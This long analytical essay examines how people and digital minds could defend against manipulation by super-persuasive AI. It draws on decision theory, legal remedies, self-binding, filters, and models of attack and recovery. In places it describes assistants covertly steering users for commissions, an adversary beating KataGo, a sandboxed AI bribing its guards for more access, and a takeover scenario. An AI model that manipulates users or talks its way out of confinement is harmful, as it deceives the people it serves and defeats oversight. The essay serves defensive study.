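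A legal duty of loyalty would require an assistant's owner to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer must with a client. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that companies holding people's data should owe them duties of this kind. Such a duty would go further than rules against hidden ads. An assistant that steered the baker towards the mill for a commission could breach it without saying anything false. Lina Khan and David Pozen object that directors also owe duties to shareholders, who profit from the conduct the duty would forbid. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because the baker can't sue over an offer she never knew about. A court could order the owner to hand over records of payments for its assistant's recommendations, but only after somebody became suspicious.

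Outside auditors could look for such patterns without waiting for a complaint. Ginis and Klein want developers to measure flattery and persuasive power before they release a model widely, and propose a shared register of manipulation techniques like those for software flaws. An audit before release can't catch a prompt that someone changes afterward, as happened with Grok. Random testing is also likely to miss narrow targeting. If a captured assistant misleads people in only one conversation in 10,000, an auditor who runs 1,000 random test conversations has about a 10% chance of encountering it at least once. Access to the logs and training records would help auditors more, but the owner controls those too.

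A country could fund an assistant as it funds a public broadcaster, so that the provider would not need to sell anything. Swiss universities released an open model, Apertus, in 2025. But public funding could also make it easier for the government to take control of the assistant. An independent board and long-term funding can help, but a determined government can replace the board. A public assistant seems safer as one option among several than as the filter everyone uses.

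The baker could also use several filters that check each other. If three independent assistants each have a 5% chance of capture, the chance that all three are captured is one in 8,000, and one honest assistant is enough to show her the missing mills. This is the only remedy here that deals directly with omissions. It costs more, and it gives more companies access to her affairs. Honest assistants will also often disagree, so she would have to work out whether a difference came from capture or from a different view of which mill is best. And if all three run on one model, they may all leave out the same mills.

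### Sealed groups

When people choose their own filters, some will pick ones that remove everything they disagree with. A political movement or a church could offer its members a filter that hides its critics. Jakesch and colleagues' results suggest that the members wouldn't see much wrong with it, because people in the study were a third as likely to notice the assistant's slant when they already agreed with it.

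People have long chosen newspapers that suit them, but a newspaper can't remove its rivals from the newsstand. A filter that handles everything a person reads can hide competing filters and any report that it is biased. Even people who chose the filter freely might then never see a reason to reconsider.

On the other hand, Fisher and colleagues found that people moved towards the views of a chatbot that opposed their politics after about five exchanges on average. If that holds outside the laboratory, even occasional contact with the other side could shift a group's views somewhat, so a filter would have to block nearly all such contact to prevent it.

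A rule could require every filter to keep a list of what it removed and to let its user leave without losing her data. That would leave the choice with her, though few people would read the list. A stricter rule could require every filter to show its user some opposing views. Whoever decided which views count as opposing, and which are too false or dangerous to include, would then have a say in every filter.

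## Closing off and binding oneself in advance

Someone who can't trust her filter and doubts she would win the argument herself can refuse to listen. Closedness, the deliberate refusal of some inputs or some changes of mind, needs no software and works however clever the persuader is. But it also keeps out honest advice, so its value depends on how badly she would handle what she heard.

### Why a perfect reasoner would listen

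In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers a perfect reasoner's expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 article by Hosiasson.

Suppose the mill's contract is equally likely to gain the baker 3,000 euros or lose her 4,000. Signing would lose her 500 euros on average, so she should refuse. Now a friend who is right about such contracts 80% of the time offers a free opinion. If he approves, signing is worth 0.8 × 3,000 − 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,600 euros on average. If he disapproves, she refuses and loses nothing. He approves half the time, so listening to him is worth 800 euros. In general,

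average over reports of [best expected payoff given that report] ≥ best expected payoff without a report.

She could always do the same thing whatever the report said, so choosing separately for each report can't be worse on average, though a particular report may still mislead her.

Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set out what the proof assumes. Getting the information must take no money or time, must not mean missing other opportunities, and must not change the facts on which the decision depends. The reasoner must update her beliefs by Bayes' rule, choose whatever then has the highest expected payoff, and know beforehand that she will do both. Threats can break these conditions. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a threat works only if it reaches its target, so even a perfect reasoner may gain by being impossible to contact.

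### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a manipulator can steer even a perfect reasoner, though Good's theorem seems to leave him little room to do so. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, and convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run, but must by law report the results in full.

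His best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three out of seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it gives these results:

| | Incriminated | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 |

Half of the 60 incriminated defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why. She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. Listening hasn't left her worse off, as Good's theorem requires, but it hasn't helped her either, and 30 innocent people are in prison. A thorough investigation would have made her right every time.

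A stricter standard of proof would reduce the prosecutor's influence without eliminating it. Suppose the judge thinks convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, and therefore convicts only when she is at least 90% sure of guilt. The prosecutor can then get at most 30/0.9, or about 33, convictions, with only about three of them of innocent people.

So a persuader who has to report his evidence truthfully can waste a perfect reasoner's chance to learn, and can use her to harm others, but he can't make her worse off on average by her own standards. He can do that only to a listener who misreads the evidence. The theorem also assumes her values are fixed, so it doesn't cover conversations that change what she wants.

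### Why real listeners misread evidence

People often treat sources as independent when they aren't. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) proves that a sender with enough sources can lead someone who makes this mistake to almost any belief, whatever the truth is.

In one of their examples, the sender wants the listener to be at least two-thirds sure of the wrong one of two equally likely answers. Suppose a saboteur wants a baker to choose the worse of two mills, A and B. The baker reads ten reviews, knows that each one picks the better mill 60% of the time, and assumes that the reviewers work separately, but the saboteur coordinates them. If A is better, all ten pick A a third of the time, and the rest of the time four pick A and six pick B. Each review is still right 60% of the time, so checking the reviewers one by one would not reveal the coordination.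 When the baker sees six votes for B and four for A, she calculates odds of (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 to 1 in favour of B. She is fooled two-thirds of the time. With a single review, the saboteur could fool her only a third of the time, and with three reviews half of the time.

Someone who knew how the saboteur had linked the reviews could always identify the better mill from the same ten reviews. Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case because the listener suspects no link and the sender can use any number of sources. But an adversary who runs many accounts or chatbots may come close to those conditions.

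Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with 60 possible hand positions and no markings. Someone who glances at it can tell where the hand points only to within one position on either side. If it points to 53, she learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she thinks an even number is twice as likely as an odd one. If the hand points to an even number, she favours odd. Suppose she is offered two bets at 60 cents each, one that pays a dollar if the number is odd and one that pays a dollar if it is even. Without looking, she would refuse both, since each is worth only 50 cents on average. After a glance, she will always buy the losing one. If she knows this about herself, she should neither look nor bet. Philosophers dispute whether this correctly describes what she learns from a glance, but if it does, even someone who follows Bayes' rule can have a reason not to look.

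Good's theorem also assumes that the reasoner can put an exact probability on everything. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem doesn't extend to people with imprecise beliefs, under the plausible decision rules for such beliefs. Most people's beliefs about contracts and politics are surely imprecise.

### Ignoring arguments one can't evaluate

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit his theories about planetary catastrophes. The book seemed obviously correct to him, but so did the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals of the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other eccentric historians, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field, and now accepts what professors of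 archaeology think without weighing the case against it.

Bayes' rule supports him, because a convincing argument is evidence for its conclusion only if arguments for false conclusions tend to sound less convincing. Ordinary speakers usually find it harder to argue for something false, which is why their arguments are normally worth hearing. If a machine could argue equally well for anything, hearing its argument should leave the odds unchanged.

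It makes sense to avoid talking to a superhumanly persuasive machine because a real listener, unlike a perfect reasoner, may come to believe its argument even if she knows in advance that the argument is worthless as evidence.

Alexander thinks most people should usually refuse to take strange arguments seriously, though he trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He admits that this also protects false beliefs, because sceptics sound strange to people who believe in astrology. He also thinks people who never learn to ignore arguments are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but that only they can discover that something everyone accepts is wrong.

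A law student who commented on the essay suggested a case where stubbornness may have been right. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, which many educated people supported with arguments that seemed excellent at the time. Only Pierce Butler, a conservative Catholic, dissented, and he gave no reasons. The commenter thought Butler was wrong about everything else, so the case shows that resisting a seemingly good argument can be right, but not that stubborn people are right more often.

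### The dogmatism paradox

The philosopher Saul Kripke found an argument for closedness that seems to prove too much. Suppose the baker knows that her oven passed its safety inspection. Any evidence that it failed must then be misleading, because it supports a false claim. She doesn't want to lose a true belief, so she should resolve now to ignore all such evidence, including a letter from the inspector. The same reasoning would apply to everything anybody knows.

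Gilbert Harman replied that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the letter arrives, the baker may no longer know that the oven passed. If so, she has no reason to think the letter is misleading and should take it seriously.

According to *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016), Kripke answered that he meant "a resolution made in advance", while the person still has the knowledge. Harman's reply explains why she would be wrong to dismiss the letter when it arrives, but not why she would be wrong to decide today to throw it away. Other philosophers reject a step in the argument, for example by denying that knowing something always puts a person in a position to know that all contrary evidence is misleading. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* instead accepts the conclusion for a person who cares only about keeping true beliefs and avoiding false ones. It adds that the advice may be useless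 to someone who can't tell which of her beliefs are knowledge, just as "drink the cure" is useless to a patient who doesn't know which cup holds it.

Kripke granted that such resolutions are sometimes rational, and banks rely on their customers to make one. They tell customers that no employee will ever ask for their PIN. A skilled caller might give enough detail to make a customer doubt this, and if she weighed his evidence fairly, she might tell him the number. A customer who had already decided to hang up on anyone who asked would be safe. She would lose almost nothing by this, because honest callers never ask for a PIN.

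### Echo chambers

A cult leader can use the bank's method by telling members that outsiders will call the group a fraud and that anyone who does so is lying. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this technique evidential preemption. It also defeats Harman's reply, because the members have a reason to distrust the contrary evidence before they hear it.

C. Thi Nguyen explained in 2020 why such groups are hard to leave. He distinguished epistemic bubbles, whose members don't hear other views, from echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust everyone who holds them. Exposure to outside views can burst a bubble, but it can strengthen an echo chamber because its leader has predicted the criticism. Members of an echo chamber may reason carefully from what they have been taught and still reach the wrong conclusion, so critical thinking lessons may not help them.

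A warning's form therefore can't show whether it is protective. The bank's warning covers one request, and a customer can check it by calling the number on her card or asking another bank. The cult's warning covers every outside source, including any a member could use to check it. A resolution to ignore evidence is safest when it is narrow and leaves an independent way to find out if it was a mistake.

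Nguyen's example of an escape is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent American white nationalist family. A Jewish fellow student invited him to regular Friday dinners, and over about two years he came to trust people he had learned to despise, then gave up the movement. He had to trust them before their arguments could affect him. A patient manipulator could win someone's trust in the same way, and an outsider who saw only the dinners couldn't easily tell the manipulator from a sincere friend.

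### Ulysses and the mast

Self-binding means restricting one's own later choices because one expects to be influenced. Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) discusses the classic example, from Homer, in which the Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. The wax protects the crew by keeping them from hearing the song, while Ulysses hears it and wants to go to the Sirens but can't. Binding one's actions thus lets a person hear a dangerous message without acting on it, although the message still changes her mind for a while.

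Schelling described a modern version at a clinic in Denver, where people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff, who would send it if a random test found the drug. A doctor, for example, might address the letter to her licensing board. Schelling also asked what an obstetrician should do if a woman forbids anaesthesia in advance and then demands it during labour. By the time she demands it, she knows something about the pain that she didn't know before, so her earlier request isn't necessarily the wiser one.

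Some patients with bipolar disorder make a "Ulysses contract", asking doctors to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. Dutch law has allowed a version of this since 2008. The contract protects a patient from judgements she expects to regret, but relatives or doctors could dismiss any later disagreement as a symptom. A contract is harder to abuse if it lists the signs that activate it and names someone independent to check for them.

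### Delays, shared decisions, constitutions and closed communities

Waiting periods work against influence that fades. The European Union gives people 14 days to cancel most contracts made online or on their doorstep. In the large 2025 experiments with chatbots, more than a third of the effect on opinions remained after a month, so two weeks would remove only part of it. The contract also stands unless the buyer acts to cancel it. A rule that voided it unless she confirmed it after two weeks would protect her better, because a persuader would have to convince her twice, though he could keep talking to her in the meantime. Delay can also be used to pressure people, as when some American states made women wait up to 72 hours for an abortion.

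Requiring several people to agree makes deception harder. If an attacker has a 30% chance of deceiving each of two people independently, his chance of deceiving both is 9%. The rule also blocks some good proposals, since two people who each independently accept a good proposal 90% of the time will both accept it only 81% of the time. The gain shrinks if one message can deceive everyone. An attacker can also impersonate the group, as scammers did at Arup by filling a video call with fake colleagues. People with a veto can be bribed to use it. In the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could annul all the work of a parliamentary session, and in the eighteenth century foreign powers paid deputies to block reform.

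Constitutions stop a temporary majority from changing basic rules while it is angry or afraid. Amending the US Constitution normally takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. But the original text barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves, which protected slave traders even if everyone else turned against the trade. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster revised his earlier view of constitutions as self-binding, because those who write them often bind other people. Keeping error-corrected copies of a digital mind's values could make them far harder to amend than any constitution.

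A community that restricts media keeps out persuaders its members couldn't resist individually. Many Amish congregations in North America ban television and decide as a group which new devices to allow. People accept the church's rules when they join as adults, but by then they have grown up under them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court let Amish parents end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas objected that nobody had asked most of the children what they wanted, and that they might want to be pianists or astronauts. The restrictions also give power to whoever decides what to keep out, and that person may use it to hide their own misconduct.

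### Cutting off all contact

In 2018, the computer engineer Wei Dai considered the most complete form of closing oneself off, which is to cut all contact with the outside world. This would include avoiding other people, because any of them might be repeating what a hostile AI had told them. Dai thought such isolation would badly damage a person's moral development, since people often discover their moral mistakes through others. A slave owner who had sealed himself off in 1800 might have kept his views on slavery for life.

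Dai also suggested a way to keep the protection with fewer drawbacks. Emulations of people could live together in a familiar, supportive virtual environment, where they would have time to reflect and no manipulator could reach them. A powerful AI could then take as its final goal whatever this group would eventually conclude.

Running the emulations would take too much computing, so the AI would start by treating what living people said as evidence about what the group would conclude. If someone later corrupted the living people, a sufficiently capable AI could stop relying on them and work out the group's conclusions directly. The emulations might never need to exist, which would make them hard to threaten or deceive. An attacker could still interfere with the description of the group or with the AI's reasoning about it.

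Readers raised doubts about the protected group. One thought that reflection can go badly wrong, and that gut feeling stops people from acting on a grand theory that calls for mass killing. Another would rather trust people who were in a situation than people judging it from a safe distance. A defender of the idea replied that the group could choose any experience it thought it needed. But someone would have to decide which experiences were safe to let in, and a manipulator would want to influence that choice.

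In 2018, the astronomer Michael Hippke and the physicist John Learned argued that nobody could be certain of making a message from an extraterrestrial civilisation safe to read. People could print a short text or a picture and study it on paper, though even a short text might cause panic. Anything more complex would need a computer to interpret it, and nobody could rule out in advance that the message contained a harmful program.

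An untrusted program could be run in isolation, on a computer on the Moon that its guards could destroy. But if the program turned out to be intelligent, it might offer the guards a cure for cancer in return for more access. The guards would have to pay attention to the program to learn anything from it, which would give it a chance to persuade them.

That left a choice between destroying the message unread and taking the risk. Hippke and Learned favoured reading it, because they thought the danger small and the possible benefit large. Good's theorem can't settle the choice, because it assumes that getting information does no harm in itself, and a message that can act on its reader might. Refusing to read the message would work only if everyone refused, and anyone with a suitable radio telescope might receive the same signal.

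### Deciding when to open again

Ulysses' crew untied him once the ship was out of range of the Sirens' song. They could judge this from the ship's position, without evaluating his pleas or listening for the song themselves. Most dangers have no such visible limit. A person hiding from a persuasive AI can't simply travel out of its range, and asking it whether it is still dangerous would expose her to its persuasion again.

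She could set an expiry date, so that her isolation ends unless she renews it. But without news from outside, she would be deciding with the same information that led her to isolate herself, so she would probably renew. A trustee who stayed in contact with the world could decide for her, but the attacker would then concentrate on the trustee, who might also enjoy being the only one who knows what is happening.

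A group could send out a scout to listen and report. If the scout came back convinced that the outsiders were right, the group still couldn't tell from that alone whether the scout had heard a sound argument or been manipulated. Sending ten scouts would help only if the outsiders couldn't persuade all ten with the same trick.

The group could limit the damage by agreeing beforehand on a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the outsiders had kept a particular promise, and letting the scout answer only those. With three questions, the scout could give only eight possible reports, so a manipulator who had won over the scout could choose among those eight but could not pass arguments to the group. The scout would also be unable to report something important that nobody had thought to ask about.

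## Whether defence can keep up with attack at technological maturity

A filter, a backup or a period of isolation can defeat some attacks on a mind. At technological maturity, attackers and defenders would both have far better tools. Two small models show what would determine whether defence could keep up.

### Many attempts on one mind

Suppose that each attempt to manipulate the baker has a 0.1% chance of working, whatever happened in earlier attempts. If p is the chance for one attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

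1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker who tried once a day would make 1,000 attempts in less than three years. A filter that halves the chance of success per attempt lowers the total only to about 39%. Wachowiak and colleagues' warden also roughly halved the adversary's success, so a defence that looks strong in one conversation may not protect anyone for long.

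| Attempts | No filter | Filter that stops half of the successes | Filter that stops 99% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 39% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.3% | 9.5% |

If a filter halves each persuasion attempt's chance of success, an attacker can cancel the benefit by trying twice as often. At technological maturity, an attempt may require almost no resources, so the filter would have to reduce the success rate as fast as the number of attempts grew.

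Real attempts aren't independent, however. If the 0.1% means that one person in 1,000 always falls for a certain trick and the others never do, repeating the trick gains nothing. The baker may also grow warier with each attempt, but an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance the next time. The model fits best when the attacker keeps finding new tricks and the target learns little from the old ones.

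### Recovery

So far, a single success has ended the contest. But people do leave cults, and an emulation's friends could restore an earlier copy of it. Suppose that in each period an attacker captures a share a of the free minds, meaning that he takes control of their beliefs or values, and that a share r of the captured minds recover. If x is the captured share of the population, it changes in each period by

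a(1 − x) − r × x.

Suppose that in each period a fraction a of free minds are captured and a fraction r of captured minds recover. The captured share of all minds stops changing when it reaches a/(a + r). If a and r are both 5%, half of all minds end up captured. If r is 45% instead, only 10% do. To reach 10% by prevention alone, with r still at 5%, the defenders would have to cut a to about 0.6%.

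If captured minds never recover, prevention has to be perfect. An attacker who captures 0.1% of the remaining free minds per period will have half of the population after about 700 periods and eventually nearly everyone. If 1% of captured minds recover each period, the attacker never has more than about 9%. Since repeated attempts make perfect prevention almost impossible, defenders may do better to improve recovery, for example by helping people notice that they have changed, keep friends outside the attacker's reach and reverse their decisions.

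But the recovery rate r may not stay constant. Derek Black left white nationalism because of friendships with people outside the movement. Captured minds that need such help will recover more slowly as free minds become scarce. Suppose r is 5% when nearly everyone is free and shrinks in proportion to the free share of the population. If the capture rate a is also 5%, the attacker eventually captures everyone, instead of half the population as when r is constant. If r starts at 45%, the attacker captures only 11%.

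Finnveden's *Project ideas* raises the similar worry that once people's ability to form sound beliefs gets bad enough, it may not correct itself, because they can no longer judge what would improve it. AI could also work directly against recovery. *A sketch of AI-driven epistemic lock-in*, labelled "speculative fiction", describes AI systems that help people keep false beliefs indefinitely, which would put r close to zero.

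Recovery can also come too late. Even if a population recovers within a month, the attacker's candidate could win an election held during that month and then ban whatever helped people recover.

### Why attackers may have the advantage

In 2018, Wei Dai gave reasons to expect that manipulating people will be easier than protecting them. Machine learning models often fail on unusual inputs as well as on adversarial ones, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. People's sense of what matters developed in ordinary circumstances, so their judgements may be almost random in very strange ones.

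AI could create such circumstances without any attacker. It might give people new powers faster than their moral ideas could adapt, or offer them pleasures more addictive than video games. If people asked it for help with a moral question, it might sincerely produce arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

Readers disputed the comparison with machine learning. One pointed out that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange, and that such reasoning has worked well far outside the environment humans evolved in. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning check each other, but said both can err in the same direction, as when someone wants a conclusion to be true. He thought this check would often work against human manipulators, though cults show it can fail, and doubted it would work against much stronger ones.

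People might be able to tell that their values have misfired only afterwards, in which case their safety depends on whether they can still recover. Another reader's argument leaves out this possibility, holding that the problem is unsolvable if people can never tell and imaginary if they can, because they would then already be safe.

Dai argues that success is easier to measure for deliberate attacks than for defence. Someone training an AI to manipulate can easily check whether the target now holds the intended belief or does what the attacker wants. Training an AI to protect people requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information, and there is no clear test for that. The evidence so far fits this argument. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on shifts in opinion, whereas the two human judges in Smith and colleagues' study agreed only moderately about which tactics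 a chatbot was using.

The difficulty varies by subject, though. One of the funds in the warden trial was worse for the investor, so a developer could train a warden on how often its users choose well. Developers have no comparable way to score choices on moral and political questions, which Dai worries about most.

Dai also thinks that simple values are easier to protect. Someone who only wants to increase the glory of his god can tell his AI to block every message that might change his mind, because he thinks he has nothing left to learn. A person who is unsure what is right can't do this, because she wants to hear good arguments. In the recovery model, if even 0.1% of the uncertain become certain each period and the certain never change their minds, nearly everyone will eventually be certain.

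This prediction assumes that people who are certain of their views lose no wealth or power by refusing outside ideas. Today they usually lose some, because they also miss useful discoveries. At technological maturity the loss may be small, because a good enough filter could let in engineering knowledge and keep out ethical arguments.

### Whether capable systems stay exploitable

AI systems that are hard to fool could protect everyone else. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives reasons to doubt that AI systems will become hard to fool as they become more capable. KataGo, a program for the board game Go, plays better than any human. Researchers trained an adversary against it with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the adversary beat a superhuman version of it in 97% of games. They later found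 an attack that won 76% of games even when KataGo examined 10 million positions. One of the researchers, a Go player, adapted the trick within a few games and often beat a similar program with it.

The essay gives a 35% chance that AI systems will never become robust enough to rule out catastrophic exploitation, and a 20% chance that they will become that robust before AI transforms the world. These are subjective estimates from 2023.

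The essay also describes cryptography, where defence eventually won. Codebreakers defeated cipher after cipher for most of history, and the Data Encryption Standard of 1975 was broken in 1999. Its successor, adopted in 2001, still seems secure in practice after more than two decades of attempts to break it. But cryptographers could replace a weak cipher with a new design, which nobody can do with a human brain. A cipher's task is also simpler, since it only has to resist everyone without the key, while a mind has to resist bad arguments and stay open to good ones from the same strangers.

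### What persuasive machines do to good arguments

An attacker could do damage without persuading anyone. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* considers AI that is far more persuasive than people but not reliably truthful, and that anyone can use. When arguments from such systems are common, people have less reason to trust any belief they reached by listening to arguments. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. It weakens people's grounds for a belief without giving them evidence that the belief is false, just as learning that a wall is lit by a red lamp weakens someone's reason to think the wall is red.

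Suppose the baker hears convincing arguments for 60% of the true conclusions that people argue for and 20% of the false ones. A convincing argument triples the odds that a conclusion is true, so it raises her confidence from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that half of the arguments come from machines that can argue convincingly for 90% of conclusions, true or false, and that she can't tell which half. She then hears convincing arguments for 75% of true conclusions and 55% of false ones, so a convincing argument raises her confidence only to 58%. If nine-tenths of the arguments come from machines, it raises her confidence to about 51%.

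A person who stops trusting arguments because a machine might have made them loses most of what she could have learned from honest people, even if no machine ever deceives her. Knowing who made an argument would restore much of its value. A digital signature could prove that a message came from her sister, but not that her sister thought of the argument herself instead of hearing it from a machine.

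This problem depends on the machines being unreliable. If they argued convincingly only for true conclusions, a convincing argument would be better evidence than it is now. According to the paper, unreliability is plausible because of technical problems in training AI to be truthful.

### Why people may be hard to move

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks fears of mass persuasion are mostly misplaced. In an 80,000 Hours interview, he argued that communication can last only if listeners benefit from it on average, because otherwise they would evolve to stop listening. He rejects the idea of an arms race in which liars became cleverer and gullible listeners slowly became sceptical. Our ape relatives are more sceptical than we are, and a chimpanzee will usually ignore a person who points to help it find something. Humans can accept much more of what others tell them because they check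 both the claim and the person making it.

People also respond to good arguments. Mercier described laboratory studies that used puzzles with a provable answer. Most people get them wrong and feel sure they are right, but readily change their minds when someone explains the solution.

He expects people's limited attention to constrain persuasive AI. The internet already has more articles on any subject than anyone will read, so another thousand make no difference, and people stop listening to sources that keep misleading them. He added that he knew little about language models.

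The interview took place before the large trials of 2025 and 2026, which partly support him, since most of the AI's effect on opinions faded within months. Researchers also had to pay people for their attention. But people already give an assistant their attention because they find it useful, so limited attention protects them less from an assistant than from a propagandist's articles.

The evolutionary argument is weaker at technological maturity, because it explains why people are careful with the kinds of messages their ancestors received, and evolution takes many generations to respond to new ones. Mercier's interviewer compared persuasive AI to junk food, which tempts people because their tastes evolved when food was scarce. Mercier replied that even most overweight people eat only about 10% more than they should. But eating slightly too much every day adds up, and being influenced slightly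 every day might too.

People who suspect a trick can still refuse to listen. This may be the most reliable protection that Mercier describes, though it can also close them off to the truth. Mercier thinks that people today go wrong more by rejecting truths than by believing falsehoods.

### An AI on each person's side

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company builds superhuman AI. In one ending, the AI has goals of its own and kills nearly everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks the result could be quite different if both sides had advanced AI.

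Against persuasion, he proposes that people get their information from many separate places, and that each person have an AI on her own device that is loyal to her. She would then face the super-persuader with the help of an analyser only slightly less intelligent than it. He cites a Taiwanese phone app that checks messages for scams and rumours as an early example. If there isn't time to equip everybody, he would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions. The finding that weak wardens still protect simulated users is encouraging for this plan.

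Buterin also draws hope from computer security. Attackers with a superhuman tool for finding bugs will find many if developers lack it, but developers who have it can find the bugs before they release the software. He expects some flaws to remain where working out what people want is harder than writing the code. Manipulation seems to be such a case, because an analyser has to know which influences its user would welcome. Developers also can't test and repair a human brain as they can unreleased software.

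In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on the essay, Kokotajlo (2025) asked who would build the analysers. In his scenario's bad ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone until it is too late. OpenBrain's closest rival is a Chinese company whose AI is just as untrustworthy, and American leaders wouldn't trust its analyser anyway. He thinks an honest company six months behind would probably lose.

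He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but at least one of them would still need trustworthy AI. He expects the extra work of making AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than three months.

Tom Davidson thought a six-month gap might be small, because building the physical infrastructure for a takeover could take years. That is a fair point about weapons, but an attack by conversation needs no factories. Davidson also suggested that a company ask both its AI and human experts for the 50 most promising defences, and become suspicious if the AI left out a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what the omission meant. He compared this to how the public sees AI companies today, which don't adopt every sensible safeguard against their own power but can always point to other good projects.

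Abram Demski added that even hundreds of companies might not provide independent help if they trained similar systems on similar data. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. So far, defences have lagged behind the threat. Wardens were still experiments in 2026, when chatbots already had hundreds of millions of users.

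Kokotajlo accepts that slower progress would leave more time for defence, and he shares Buterin's worry about relying on one dominant AI. The two differ mostly about whether power will be spread widely enough for anyone to build the defences.

At technological maturity, a six-month lead would hardly matter, because almost nothing would be left to invent. The outcome would depend on who had kept control of enough computers to use the inventions. *AI for AI for Epistemics*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, predicts that anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong tools for finding out what is true. That would help only people who had kept computing power of their own.

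Giving everyone the same AI would not make the contest fair. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes a warning from Hackenburg and colleagues that the companies supplying persuasive AI could favour one side by choosing which positions their models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues also expect cheap persuasion to help small charities and people without lawyers against richer opponents. In *Sophistry on steroids?* (2025), McKenna fears that a few powerful actors will dominate the "marketplace of arguments" from which people take their reasons.

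### Whether truth is easier to defend

*AI for epistemics*, also from Forethought, describes a possible future in which finding out what is true is easier than lying. There is some reason to hope for this, because true claims are consistent with each other, so a liar has to anticipate checks that an honest witness could pass without preparing. If the mill's agent claims that flour prices have risen every year for a decade, the baker's adviser could check this against public records in a second.

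Current evidence does not show that true claims automatically win out over false ones. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found that the models could do this. An attacker can also persuade people with one-sided selections of true facts, and *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* expresses doubt that a debate between two AIs would reliably expose this.

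A commenter on that post expected most AI systems to have about as much influence as human technical advisers, who often exaggerate threats in their own field and whom politicians don't fully trust. The commenter made an exception for AI that was superintelligent at persuasion or decision-making, and technological maturity would presumably include both.

Truth probably favours the defender where people can check a claim against something the attacker doesn't control. People can do this more easily for prices and contracts than for questions about what a person should value. Forethought expects feedback loops to push people's understanding towards much better or much worse outcomes. That fits the version of the recovery model in which free minds help captured ones. In that version, what happens to everyone depends on whether recovery starts out faster than capture.

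### Unaided people, people with AI advisers and digital minds

| Mind | Chance of capture | Recovery | What the defence depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided person | Grows as attackers improve, since the brain stays the same | Slow, usually with help from others | Refusing to listen |
| Person with an AI adviser | Depends on how far the adviser lags behind the attacker | Faster, if the adviser notices changes and decisions are reversible | Who controls the adviser |
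| Digital mind | May be high, because an attacker can rehearse on copies or edit the file | Minutes, with a clean backup | Who controls the computer and the backups |

An unaided person's brain stays the same while the attacker improves, but physics limits the attacker too. If words can persuade people only up to a limit, as Mercier believes, the attacker would reach that limit long before maturity and gain nothing from further inventions. The slowed AI that did no better than debaters is weak evidence for such a limit, because that AI hadn't rehearsed on anyone. People might strengthen their brains with implants, but any implant that could do this would also give an attacker a way in.

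Advisers that shared reports of manipulation, as spam filters share reports of spam, could all block a trick after its first known success, so an attacker would need a new trick for each victim or two. But sharing reports would have to reveal something about private conversations, and it wouldn't help against an argument tailored to one person.

A digital mind can recover fastest, by restoring a backup, but the backup has the same weakness that the attacker used. If a message captured the baker on Tuesday, it would probably also capture her Monday backup. Her friends would have to tell the restored copy what had happened, or block the message before it arrived. She could also have a temporary copy read suspicious messages first while a friend watched how it changed, if she could justify creating a mind for that purpose and then deleting it.

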